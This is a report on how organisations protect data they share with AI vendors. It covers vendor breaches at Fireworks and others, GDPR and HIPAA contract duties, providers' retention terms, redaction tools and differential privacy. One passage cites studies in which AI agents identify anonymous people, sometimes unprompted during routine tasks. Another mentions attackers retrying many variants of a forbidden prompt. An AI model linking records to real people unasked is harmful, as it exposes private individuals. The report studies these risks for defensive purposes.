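Cursor had also separated some of its systems well. It ships its main program from a different code-hosting system, which the intruder never reached, and no release-signing keys leaked. After its own monitoring detected the intruder, Cursor disabled Fireworks' key and replaced every credential in its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure. It also restricted more of its credentials to work only from the intended network. That would stop a thief who copies a key and uses it from another network, but not one working from inside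 the vendor's machines.

Neither company has disclosed when the intruder copied the traces or when Fireworks told Cursor about the stolen key. The tampered extension appeared 23 days after Fireworks first found misuse of its credentials. If the intruder copied the traces early in October, a prompt warning might have given Cursor time to replace the exposed credentials, but there would have been little time if the copying happened in the last week.

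### Notion: transcripts without names

Notion ran open-weight models on Fireworks for its own product. It also had Fireworks sort chats with Notion's AI assistant into categories for Insights, a feature that shows customers how their staff use AI. According to Notion (2026), the stolen data included chat transcripts for Insights from fewer than 1% of its workspaces.

For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. They also left out the results of tool calls (text the assistant had fetched from documents or other programs). These precautions make the theft much less harmful than a theft of labelled chats would have been.

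A transcript can identify its author even without a label. Someone who asks an assistant to shorten a letter about a named employee's dismissal reveals that name, and probably the company's. Notion therefore advises affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any password or key they pasted into a chat. It also lets them review their own transcripts in their workspaces, so it must have matched most of the unlabelled chats to their owners, presumably by comparing them with its own records. A thief does not have those records, but the example shows that removing labels is not enough to make data anonymous.

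Notion's timeline shows how an early report can mislead. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data. Notion examined the data and found only made-up test records. Notion still disconnected its systems by the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have taken customer data. Fireworks confirmed the final dataset on 8 November, and Notion contacted affected customers the next day.

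Notion was right to disconnect before it had proof of harm. Deleting the data was also sensible, but it did not affect the copies the thieves had already made. Fireworks was still able to give Notion the affected dataset four days after the deletion, probably from a copy preserved for the investigation. Before deleting its files at a vendor during an incident, a customer should ask the vendor to preserve evidence of which files the intruder opened. Otherwise, neither may be able to work out whom to warn.

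Fireworks has no evidence that intruders saw prompts or answers passing through its live model service, where it stores nothing by default. That default did not protect the Insights transcripts, because they were stored in a dataset.

### One intruder or several

All three customers trace their losses to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them all. The theft from Uber on 7 October fits the earlier intrusion because it happened more than two weeks before the cloud provider's incident. Notion and Cursor could have lost their data in either incident.

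More than one group may have been involved, even if there was a common source. Google's researchers found that some LLMjacking groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who resell it. The person who planted the extension at Cursor may have bought the key from whoever stole it. This makes little practical difference to customers, except that catching one group would not make the stolen credentials safe again.

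### Mixpanel, Braintrust and other suppliers

Limiting the data a vendor holds limits what a breach can expose. In November 2025 an intruder stole data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to measure visits to its developer platform's website. The data concerned some users of that platform and a limited number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI says the breach did not expose chats, passwords, API keys or payment details. Names and email addresses did leak, so OpenAI warned users about fraudulent messages, but it did not ask them to replace passwords or keys. It also stopped using Mixpanel.

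Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November. OpenAI received the affected dataset 17 days later, on 25 November, and published its notice the next day. That delay could have done much more harm if the data had included keys to a paid AI service instead of a list of email addresses.

Braintrust, which sells software for monitoring and testing AI applications, held its customers' keys so that it could call AI models on their behalf. SecurityWeek reports that the company learned on 4 May 2026, from a report of suspicious behaviour, that someone had broken into one of its Amazon cloud accounts. It emailed customers the next day and advised all of them to replace the keys they had used with it. According to Paganini (2026), in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*, the company also locked the account and replaced its own internal credentials.

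Braintrust confirmed harm to one customer, and three others reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI models. The leaked keys were organisation-wide. If each customer had instead issued a key only for Braintrust, with its own spending limit, the customer could have cancelled that key without interrupting anything else and seen from the bill which supplier had leaked it.

In October 2026, an open storage bucket exposed data at 302.ai, a platform that offers access to many AI models, so no stolen credential was needed. A customer cannot prevent this mistake at a vendor, but it can test its own storage by trying to open a file from an outside computer without logging in.

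Companies can also be exposed through software they install on their own machines. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway through which programs send requests to many different models, so it typically holds a key for each of them. Attackers compromised it in 2026. CX Today's *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (2026), which cites the security company CloudSEK, describes the exposure as potential, so the figure in its headline is better read as a count of companies with reason to investigate than as a count of thefts. With no vendor to disconnect, each company has to find out which version it ran and replace every key the gateway could read.

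### What went wrong repeatedly

The same few mistakes caused most of this damage. Vendors kept many customers' keys in one place, so one break-in gave access to all of them. Text that looked harmless contained passwords, as in Cursor's traces and support emails and in the payroll company's tickets. Old data added to the losses. Cursor's store still held traces from the previous year, which would not have been exposed if Cursor had already deleted them.

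Early accounts understated the damage. Fireworks at first had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' datasets, and its initial report to Notion concerned only test data. Investigators usually find more as they go on, so this need not mean that anyone was hiding something. But a customer that waits for the final list of exposed data before replacing its keys gives the thief several more weeks to use them. Customers are safer if they assume at the first notice that the intruder has everything the vendor could reach, and if they have already practised disconnecting each vendor.

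Customers also relied heavily on their vendors to tell them about exposures. Uber and Notion both learned from Fireworks that their data had been exposed. Cursor detected the intruder itself, but only after the intruder had moved beyond the data store that Cursor shared with Fireworks. To find out sooner, a customer needs its own record of how the vendor's credentials are used.

Long delays sometimes came after the vendor had told its customer. Fireworks took three days to tell Uber, and Uber's letters to its drivers are dated 32 days after that. Uber presumably spent some of this time working out whose licences were in the store and where those people lived. An organisation can shorten that step by keeping a list of whose records it has sent to each vendor.

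These cases show how breaches at AI vendors can happen, but not how often, because they are not a representative sample. American state laws generally require companies to notify people whose driver's licence numbers leak, but a company that loses unlabelled training data may have no such duty. Vendors with poor monitoring may never discover a breach, and reporters write more about Uber than about a small payroll company. For the same reasons, the cases are not evidence that Fireworks was less secure than its competitors.

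The notice times in the table count from the day the vendor discovered a problem, except where stated. The theft may have started earlier.

| Case | What the vendor held | What that opened | Who noticed | How long notice took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, through Fireworks | Credentials for a separate Uber store | Licence images and personal details of 149,346 people | Fireworks | 3 days to Uber, then 32 to drivers |
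| Cursor, through Fireworks | A read-only key to a store of coding-agent traces | More credentials, internal tools and the extension cache | Cursor | No published date for notice to Cursor; public notice within about a day of the tampered extension |
| Notion, through Fireworks | Chat transcripts, mostly unlabelled | The transcripts and any passwords pasted into them | Fireworks | 27 days to Notion from the first discovery, or 9 from the later intrusion; then 7 to customers |
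| OpenAI, through Mixpanel | Analytics data about users of a website | Names and email addresses that help with phishing | Mixpanel | 17 days until OpenAI had the dataset, then 1 to the public notice |
| Braintrust's customers | Organisation-wide keys to AI models | Use of those models at the customers' expense | Braintrust, after a report of suspicious behaviour | 1 day |

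## What contracts and certificates require of vendors

The contract between a customer and a vendor such as Fireworks largely determines how much data the vendor holds, for how long and for what purpose. For personal data about people in Europe, the law prescribes much of that contract.

### Controllers, processors and subprocessors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a subprocessor works for the processor.

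One company can be a processor for one use of data and a controller for another. Suppose a customer of the payroll company is a bakery in Dublin. The bakery is the controller of its employees' wage records, the payroll company is its processor, and the helpdesk vendor that stores the bakery's tickets is a subprocessor. But when the payroll company trains an assistant on those tickets, it probably does so for its own purposes. Article 28 of the GDPR treats a processor that chooses its own purposes as a controller for that use. The payroll company would then need its own legal ground for the training, and the bakery could object that it never instructed the company to do it. A contract that calls the company a processor would not change this, because the roles depend on what each party does.

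### The duties in Article 28

A controller must have a binding contract with each processor. Perkins Coie's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Article 28 Checklist* (2018) first lists what the contract must describe, including the purpose and duration of the work, the types of data and the groups of people concerned. The contract must also impose several duties on the processor.

The processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions. If the payroll company instructs its labelling firm to sort tickets by topic, the firm may not also train its own sorting model on them. An instruction to "provide and improve the service" would make it unclear whether the firm could do so.

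The processor must bind everyone who handles the data to confidentiality and take security measures that suit the risk. The GDPR mentions encryption and regular testing but leaves most of the detail to the parties. The payroll company should therefore write down what it expects, such as a second login step and a ban on downloads to laptops.

The processor needs the controller's written permission to engage a subprocessor. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection regulators, describes two forms of permission in its *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024). Under specific authorisation, the controller approves each company by name, and silence counts as refusal. Under general authorisation, the processor announces changes to an agreed list and can go ahead if the controller does not object in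 the time given. The processor must point out each change, and quietly updating a web page would not be enough. Large vendors usually ask for general authorisation, and a small customer that objects may have no real option but to leave.

The processor must impose the same duties on its subprocessors, although the wording may differ. If a subprocessor fails to meet them, the processor remains liable to the controller. The payroll company can therefore sue its vendor, but standard contracts often cap the vendor's liability. If the cap is one year's fees of $20,000 and a breach costs the company $100,000, it can recover at most a fifth of its loss.

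When the service ends, the processor must delete or return the data, as the controller chooses, and delete remaining copies unless European or national law requires it to keep them. The processor must also provide the information needed to show that it has met its duties, and allow audits and inspections.

The processor has to help the controller answer people who ask to see or erase their data, and report breaches to the controller "without undue delay". Because "undue" is vague, many contracts set a fixed limit for this report, such as 24 hours. The controller then normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator.

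### How far down the chain a customer has to look

Suppose the payroll company has ten vendors, and each vendor has fifteen subprocessors. The chain then contains up to $10 + 10 \times 15 = 160$ companies. If each had an independent 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.99^{160} \approx 80\%$$

The 1% is an illustration, and a breach at one of these companies might not expose the payroll company's data. The risks are also far from independent, because many vendors use the same few cloud hosts. If all ten vendors shared the same fifteen subprocessors, there would be only 25 companies and a 22% chance of a breach at one or more of them, but a breach at a shared host could expose data from all ten vendors.

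Denmark's data-protection authority asked the EDPB how far down a chain of processors and subprocessors a controller has to check. The EDPB's answer was stricter about identifying the companies than about inspecting them. Controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and subprocessor available at all times, however low the risk. Otherwise they cannot react quickly to a breach or tell people who has their data. The law firm HSF Kramer calls this a "relatively high expectation" in *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*.

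Controllers must also verify that each company offers sufficient protection, but how closely they check depends on the risk. They may rely on information from the original processor, questionnaires and outside audit reports, and should look further if the information seems incomplete or the data is sensitive. They don't have to collect every contract between a vendor and its subprocessors. The EDPB recommends checking a sample, and asking for the contract when there is reason for doubt, such as a breach. It also warns that contract clauses alone don't prove that the promised protection is in place.

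For the payroll company, this could mean making a spreadsheet with 160 rows, sending a questionnaire to each of the ten vendors and looking closely at the few companies that store bank details. Keeping the spreadsheet current is probably the hardest part, since one vendor can add a subprocessor that brings in three more.

### HIPAA, an American contrast

The United States has separate federal privacy laws for some sectors but no general equivalent of the GDPR. The best-known is HIPAA, the 1996 law on health information, which covers most health-care providers, health insurers and clearing houses that process claims. A vendor that handles patients' information for one of these organizations must sign a business associate agreement (BAA) and bind its own subcontractors to the same restrictions.

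HIPAA's requirements for vendors resemble those in Article 28 of the GDPR, but they give the customer less control. A hospital does not have to know the names of its vendor's subcontractors. The vendor must open its records to the US health department, but the hospital has a right to inspect them only if the contract grants it. The vendor must tell the hospital about a breach without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering it.

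Whether HIPAA applies also depends on who holds the information. If a ticket reveals that a baker is on leave for cancer treatment, the GDPR treats that as health data needing special protection. HIPAA would not normally apply to the same ticket at an American bakery, because neither the bakery nor the payroll company is a health-care provider or insurer.

### What AI providers promise

Standard data-protection clauses were written for vendors that store and process records. An AI provider can also train models on the records, and it may want to read them to catch people who misuse its models. The table compares the terms OpenAI and Anthropic offered business customers of their programming interfaces (APIs) in early December 2026. Anthropic's terms come from its documents *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

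| Term | OpenAI API | Anthropic API |
|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' data | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's express permission |
| Standard retention | Up to 30 days in logs used to detect abuse; some services store more | Deletion within 30 days; some services store more |
| Retention of suspicious content | Longer if the law requires it or it is reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 for the safety scores |
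| Zero data retention | By approval | By arrangement, with special rules for the most capable models |
| Services outside zero data retention | Include files, fine-tuning, evaluations and batches | Include files, batches, code execution and agents that Anthropic hosts |
| Location | Ten storage regions, of which three also offer processing | A setting on each request |

The term on training is the simplest, since both companies need the customer's permission to train on its data. They can still store the data without training on it. If the payroll company sends 2,000 questions a day to a model and the provider keeps each conversation for 30 days, the provider holds about 60,000 conversations at any time. If its software wrongly flags two conversations a day and it keeps those for two years, about 1,460 more accumulate.

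Anthropic's descriptions of its standard data retention terms differ. On its help page, it promises to delete inputs and outputs within 30 days, but in its developer documentation, it says it does not keep conversations by default, except with certain models. A customer should have the retention period written into the contract rather than rely on either page.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

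Under zero data retention, a provider promises not to store inputs and outputs after answering, but only for specified services. If the payroll company's engineers sent test tickets to OpenAI's ordinary question-and-answer service, it would not store the tickets or the grades. OpenAI's evaluation service would store the tickets until somebody deleted them. Sending the tickets as a cheaper overnight batch would also create a stored copy, which Anthropic keeps for 29 days and OpenAI keeps until somebody deletes it.

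An engineer can send data to an excluded service without noticing, because Anthropic generally does not block such requests under its older arrangement, which it now calls Legacy ZDR. Organisations that have switched on Anthropic's HIPAA settings get an error message when they try to use most features their BAA does not cover. The payroll company could get similar protection by sending all requests through its own gateway and blocking the excluded services there.

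HIPAA coverage and zero data retention are separate. Under its HIPAA arrangement, Anthropic may store health data with encryption, access controls and audit logs. Its tool for fetching web pages is eligible for zero data retention but isn't covered by the business associate agreement that HIPAA requires, so a hospital that checks only for zero data retention could break its own rules.

Both companies may also keep some content for safety reasons, even from customers with zero data retention. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they are flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires providers to report such material. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

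In June 2026 Anthropic required 30 days' retention of conversations with its most capable models on every platform that offers those models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

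OpenAI responded in August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's policy with Anthropic's. OpenAI's new system looks for patterns across conversations stored on infrastructure that the customer controls, and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar design in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It had consulted more than 100 customers, many of whom, especially those in regulated industries, had difficulty using models that required data retention.

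These designs are a reasonable answer to the conflict, but "zero retention" now applies only to the provider. The conversations remain for a while in the customer's cloud account, where the customer has to protect them. OpenAI also reserves the right, after written notice, to end a particular customer's eligibility for zero retention on a model if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and let staff read it. The payroll company should decide in advance whether it would accept those terms or switch models.

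### Location and fine-tuned models

A contract that promises storage in one region may allow processing elsewhere. Seven of OpenAI's ten regions, including the United Kingdom and Japan, offer only storage, so a model in another country may still process the text. The promise also excludes account details, usage statistics and support requests. For Anthropic's models, the data processor depends on the platform. Anthropic is the processor on its own API, but Amazon is the processor on Amazon Bedrock, so customers there need Amazon's terms.

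Deletion is harder to define when a vendor has trained a model on the customer's data. OpenAI lists uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs separately and keeps both until the customer deletes them. Deleting the files does not remove what the model learned from them. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators have to judge each case. A customer should settle deletion terms in the contract, which can name the fine-tuned weights, checkpoints, search indexes and backups and set a deletion date for each.

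### When a court overrides a deletion promise

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training models on its articles, and other publishers later joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of how it used their work, but OpenAI was deleting some of these logs, partly because users had asked it to.

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything and asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not told her whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, she directed it to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user's request or a privacy law called for deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). Days later the court declined to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris'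 *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

The order suspended OpenAI's usual promise to remove deleted chats and API content within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and users of the API without zero data retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. It also did not affect API services under zero data retention, for which OpenAI had nothing to preserve.

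The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to several dozen listed web domains, wherever the users were. A copy of a customer's test tickets that should have been deleted in June 2025 could therefore still exist long afterwards. OpenAI stores the preserved data separately, and only a small legal and security team can open it.

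OpenAI also had to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, which it had kept in the normal way. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that the sample left out business and API customers. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the logs' relevance, given the removal of identifying details and an order protecting the evidence. In March, Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

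In July 2026 the publishers in the dispute over deleted logs asked the judge to sanction OpenAI. They accused it of deleting conversations and concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) quote a lawyer for several of the newspapers who accuses OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

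Article 28 of the GDPR lets a processor depart from its customer's instructions when EU law or the law of a member state requires it. An American court order does not meet that condition, so some contracts also allow departures required by any "law or binding order of a governmental body". The European Data Protection Board does not consider this wording unlawful in itself, but thinks it unlikely to be enough for data sent outside Europe. It also rejects the argument that the clause makes a foreign order count as an instruction from the customer.

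A contract cannot require a vendor to disobey a court order. The payroll company can ask the vendor to agree to notify it promptly of any order that affects its data, seek narrower terms, and store separately whatever the vendor has to keep. The company is better protected if the vendor never stores the text.

### What the certificates examine

Vendors often answer security questions with a certificate or an auditor's report. The three most relevant differ in what the auditor checks and over what period.

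| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A vendor's controls for security and, if it chooses, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy | How an organisation manages information-security risks | How an organisation manages the risks and effects of its AI systems |
| Period | Type 1 covers one date; Type 2 covers a period, often 3 to 12 months | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | Three-year certificate with yearly checks |
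| Scope | The system that the vendor describes | The sites, teams and services named on the certificate | The AI activities named on the certificate |
| What the customer sees | A detailed report, usually under a confidentiality agreement | A short certificate and sometimes the list of chosen controls | A short certificate and sometimes the list of chosen controls |

A SOC 2 Type 2 report is more useful to a customer than an ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 certificate because it describes the auditor's tests and any failures. ISO 27001 covers whether an organisation assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects mistakes. ISO 42001 covers similar processes for AI, including assessing how a system could affect people. Its auditors examine how the organisation manages AI, so certification does not show that a particular model protects confidential data.

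A vendor with all three can still suffer a breach, because intruders may attack systems outside the audited scope. In one of the Fireworks breaches, they came in through development machines at a cloud host. An audit limited to the customer-facing service might not cover those machines. A SOC 2 report can also exclude the vendor's own suppliers, which auditors call the carve-out method.

Auditors also test samples. If a vendor should have closed 1,000 accounts of departing employees but missed 20, an auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 60% chance of finding no mistake, and an intruder needs only one of the missed accounts. The audit report also covers only a past period. A report for the year to June 2026 provides no evidence about a credential that someone gave too many permissions in September 2026.

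The payroll company can learn a good deal from a SOC 2 report in an hour by checking whether it covers the service the company buys, which suppliers it leaves out and which tests failed. The company should also read the list of controls that the auditor expects customers to operate, because the vendor may have passed the audit on the assumption that each customer removes its former employees' access.

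### Why customers still rely on them

The usual reply to these criticisms is that customers cannot inspect every supplier themselves. If each of Fireworks' more than 10,000 customers sent one auditor for one day a year, about 27 auditors would be in its offices every day, and some would need to see systems that hold other customers' data. The payroll company would spend 320 working days a year inspecting the 160 suppliers in its chain for two days each, more than one person's full-time job.

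One competent auditor whose report thousands of customers can read will find more than thousands of hurried visits, and the EDPB accepts such reports as evidence. But customers still have to decide for themselves which services to call, what data to send and when it should be deleted. If only two of the ten vendors receive unmasked tickets, the number of companies handling those tickets falls from 160 to 32. Assuming, for illustration, that each company has an independent 1% chance of a breach each year, the chance that at least one is breached falls from 80% to about 28%.

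## Technical protection of data before and during sharing

Sending unmasked tickets to fewer vendors lowers the risk of a breach, but the payroll company still has to decide what a masked ticket should contain. The first step is to remove whatever the vendor doesn't need, because a vendor can't lose, keep or train on text it never received. Other methods protect the remaining data in transit, in the vendor's storage and during processing.

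### Minimising one ticket

Suppose the company wants another company's model to grade the assistant's reply to this made-up ticket from the bakery in Dublin:

> This is Aoife Brennan at Harbour Lane Bakery in Dublin. Our pastry chef Tomas Varga has been off since 14 October for cancer treatment, and his October pay came to €1,912.40 instead of €2,390.50. You can log in as me, the password is Sourdough!88. Please hurry, he won the national croissant prize this spring and I don't want to lose him.

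| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drop unneeded fields | The text and 14 other fields, including email address, phone number and browser version | The text alone |
| Remove credentials | Sourdough!88 | REMOVED |
| Replace names with tokens | Aoife Brennan, Harbour Lane Bakery, Tomas Varga | PERSON-1, COMPANY-1, PERSON-2 |
| Generalise dates, places and sums | Dublin; 14 October; €1,912.40 instead of €2,390.50 | Ireland; the autumn; 80% of his usual pay |

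For the first step, the company should list the fields that may be shared rather than those that may not. Any field the helpdesk vendor adds later is then withheld by default.

The password needs no token because nobody should ever restore it. Aoife also has to change it, since it has already been stored in the helpdesk system.

Pseudonymisation replaces names with tokens. The company keeps the table that links tokens to names, so it can restore the names in whatever the vendor returns. Numbered tokens also let the model distinguish the person writing from the person on leave, which it might not be able to do if the names were simply blacked out. The company should issue new tokens for every ticket. If Tomas stayed PERSON-2 for years, the vendor could assemble his sick leave, pay rises and tax problems into a profile without knowing his name.

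The last step depends on the task. The grading model needs the country and the size of the shortfall, but not the exact sums. The country matters because sick-pay rules differ.

After these steps the vendor receives:

> This is PERSON-1 at COMPANY-1 in Ireland. Our pastry chef PERSON-2 has been off since the autumn for cancer treatment, and his pay for one month came to 80% of the usual amount. You can log in as me, the password is REMOVED. Please hurry, he won the national croissant prize this spring and I don't want to lose him.

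Anyone who looks up the winner of the prize can learn from the ticket that he has cancer. A filter that searches for names, numbers and places would not flag that sentence. The reply can be graded without the prize, and "sick leave" could replace the diagnosis, but only a person or a model that understands the task can recognize this. Even without the prize, other details in the ticket reduce the number of customers it could be about. If 40 of the company's 3,000 customers are bakeries, six of those are in Ireland and two of those six employ a pastry chef, a thief who also has the customer list can narrow the possibilities to two.

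Redacting data too early can also hinder retrieval because, as Bodea and colleagues point out, the system may need personal details to find the right passage. In that case, the company has to redact the text after the search and before it enters the prompt. The index still contains the personal details, and storing them as vectors gives little protection. In 2023, researchers at Cornell University reconstructed 92% of short passages word for word from their vectors.

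### What redaction tools miss

At the payroll company, software has to do most of the redaction, because nobody can read every ticket. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared several tools on 100 made-up résumés containing 900 personal details. Fixed search patterns caught 88.9% of the details. They found every email address and phone number but missed all 100 names of referees, because an unfamiliar name has no fixed format. Microsoft's Presidio, a free tool that also uses a small language model to recognise names, caught all 900. It took about 38 milliseconds per résumé, compared with about nine seconds for the model call that followed, so the added delay is no reason to skip redaction.

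The perfect score is weak evidence of how well redaction would work on real tickets, because every résumé had the same layout and there were only five different referee names. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tested redaction on 1,067 real American police reports, which are long and untidy. The table shows how many reports still contained at least one name after redaction.

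| Tool | Reports with at least one name left |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI GABRIEL with GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, the researchers' own tool | 2.1% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one counts details and the other counts whole documents. If a report mentions names 50 times and a tool catches each mention with 97.5% probability, the chance that it misses at least one is

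$$1 - 0.975^{50} \approx 72\%$$

The figure for bc2 is probably a little too low, because Walia and colleagues improved the tool by studying its mistakes on the same reports, which they acknowledge may bias the estimate. Still, the gap between bc2 and the general tools suggests that the payroll company would gain more from adapting a redactor to its own tickets than from choosing the best off-the-shelf product.

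Tickets about pay are full of numbers, which a redactor can mistake for personal data. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, a study of tutoring transcripts (2026), found that Presidio missed 159 names, while more than 90% of the passages flagged as phone numbers or driving-licence numbers were false positives. If a redactor deletes a wage because it resembles a phone number, the grader can no longer check the sum.

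The stronger tools, GABRIEL and bc2, both call OpenAI models. A company that sends tickets to an outside model for redaction has already shared the unredacted text, so the payroll company should run its redactor on its own machines, even if that means using a weaker model.

### Identifying people from what remains

Identifying the person behind an anonymous text used to take a patient investigator. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured how well AI agents with web search do it. Wen and Li had a model use public information to write an interview transcript for each of 822 people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, then asked 15 configurations of current models to name the person. The best five configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of transcripts.

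Wen and Li then tried defences on 143 of the transcripts, using 12 of the configurations.

| Defence | Average share of people named |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Masking names and similar items with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Deleting passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

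After masking with Presidio, at least one configuration still named the person in 85.3% of the transcripts. The rate is high partly because Wen and Li chose only transcripts that at least one configuration had already solved, and everyone in the study had a public profile. In 1,250 real anonymised interviews about people's work, they confirmed only 43 matches (3.4%). A baker with no online presence is at less risk than people in either group, and at much less risk than a prize-winning chef.

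False details worked best on average but have an obvious drawback for payroll questions. Some models also attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still named the right person.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) also reports a method that matched up to 68% of pseudonymous accounts with 90% of its matches correct, while the best older method matched almost none. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes link records to people during harmless tasks without being asked. A vendor's agent could therefore identify the chef while doing routine work.

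Tokenising data does not make it anonymous in law. According to the EDPB (2025), data is still personal if somebody can link it back to a person with additional information. In a July 2026 draft, the EDPB (2026) considers which means of identification someone is reasonably likely to use, including those available only through a third party. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that data may be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, but that a processor must assess it from the controller's perspective. Since the payroll company holds the table of names, its tokenised tickets would still be personal data when the labelling firm handles them.

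### Differential privacy

Redaction offers no guarantee, because nobody can list every clue a future investigator might use. Differential privacy offers a guarantee for a narrower purpose, by limiting how much a published result, such as a statistic or a trained model, can depend on any single record.

Let $M$ be a procedure that involves chance, and let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in one record. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible results,

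$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, any result is at most $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely with the chef's ticket in the data as without it. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the ticket was included or not. After seeing the result, the observer's odds can rise from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, which corresponds to a belief of

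$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}} = \frac{2.72}{3.72} \approx 73\%$$

At $\varepsilon = 2$ the limit is 88%, and at $\varepsilon = 8$ it is 99.97%, which is almost no limit. A vendor that advertises differential privacy without giving $\varepsilon$ has therefore promised very little. The term $\delta$ allows a small probability that the guarantee fails, and should be far below one divided by the number of records.

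To publish a simple count, the company first adds random noise to it. For the number of tickets about sick leave, with $\varepsilon = 1$, it can use noise that changes the count by more than three only 5% of the time. Noise of this size barely matters if the true count is 470, but it makes a count of two useless.

The definition of a record matters as much as $\varepsilon$. If the guarantee is $\varepsilon = 1$ for each ticket and one customer has written 20 tickets, the guarantee for that customer weakens to $\varepsilon = 20$, which guarantees almost no privacy. The company should treat everything from one customer as a single record.

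To train a model with differential privacy, engineers change how it learns from each batch of examples. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would improve the model's answer to that example, and the program applies the average. In private training, the program first clips each gradient $g_i$ by shrinking it to a maximum length $C$, so that no ticket can pull the model very far. It then adds random noise to the sum and divides by the batch size $B$:

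$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

In differentially private training, a clipping limit of $C = 1$ reduces an unusual ticket's gradient from length 5 to length 1, and added noise of strength $\sigma$ hides much of what remains. Every training step uses some of the privacy budget, so the engineers have to add up the total.

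The noise does less harm in large batches because the program divides it by the batch size $B$. This is a problem for the payroll company, whose update for freelancers used only 600 tickets.

Models trained privately from the start are much less accurate than ordinary ones. Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has one billion weights and a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It scored about 39% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, while the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored about 62%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the scores were about 11% and 40%. Google likened VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

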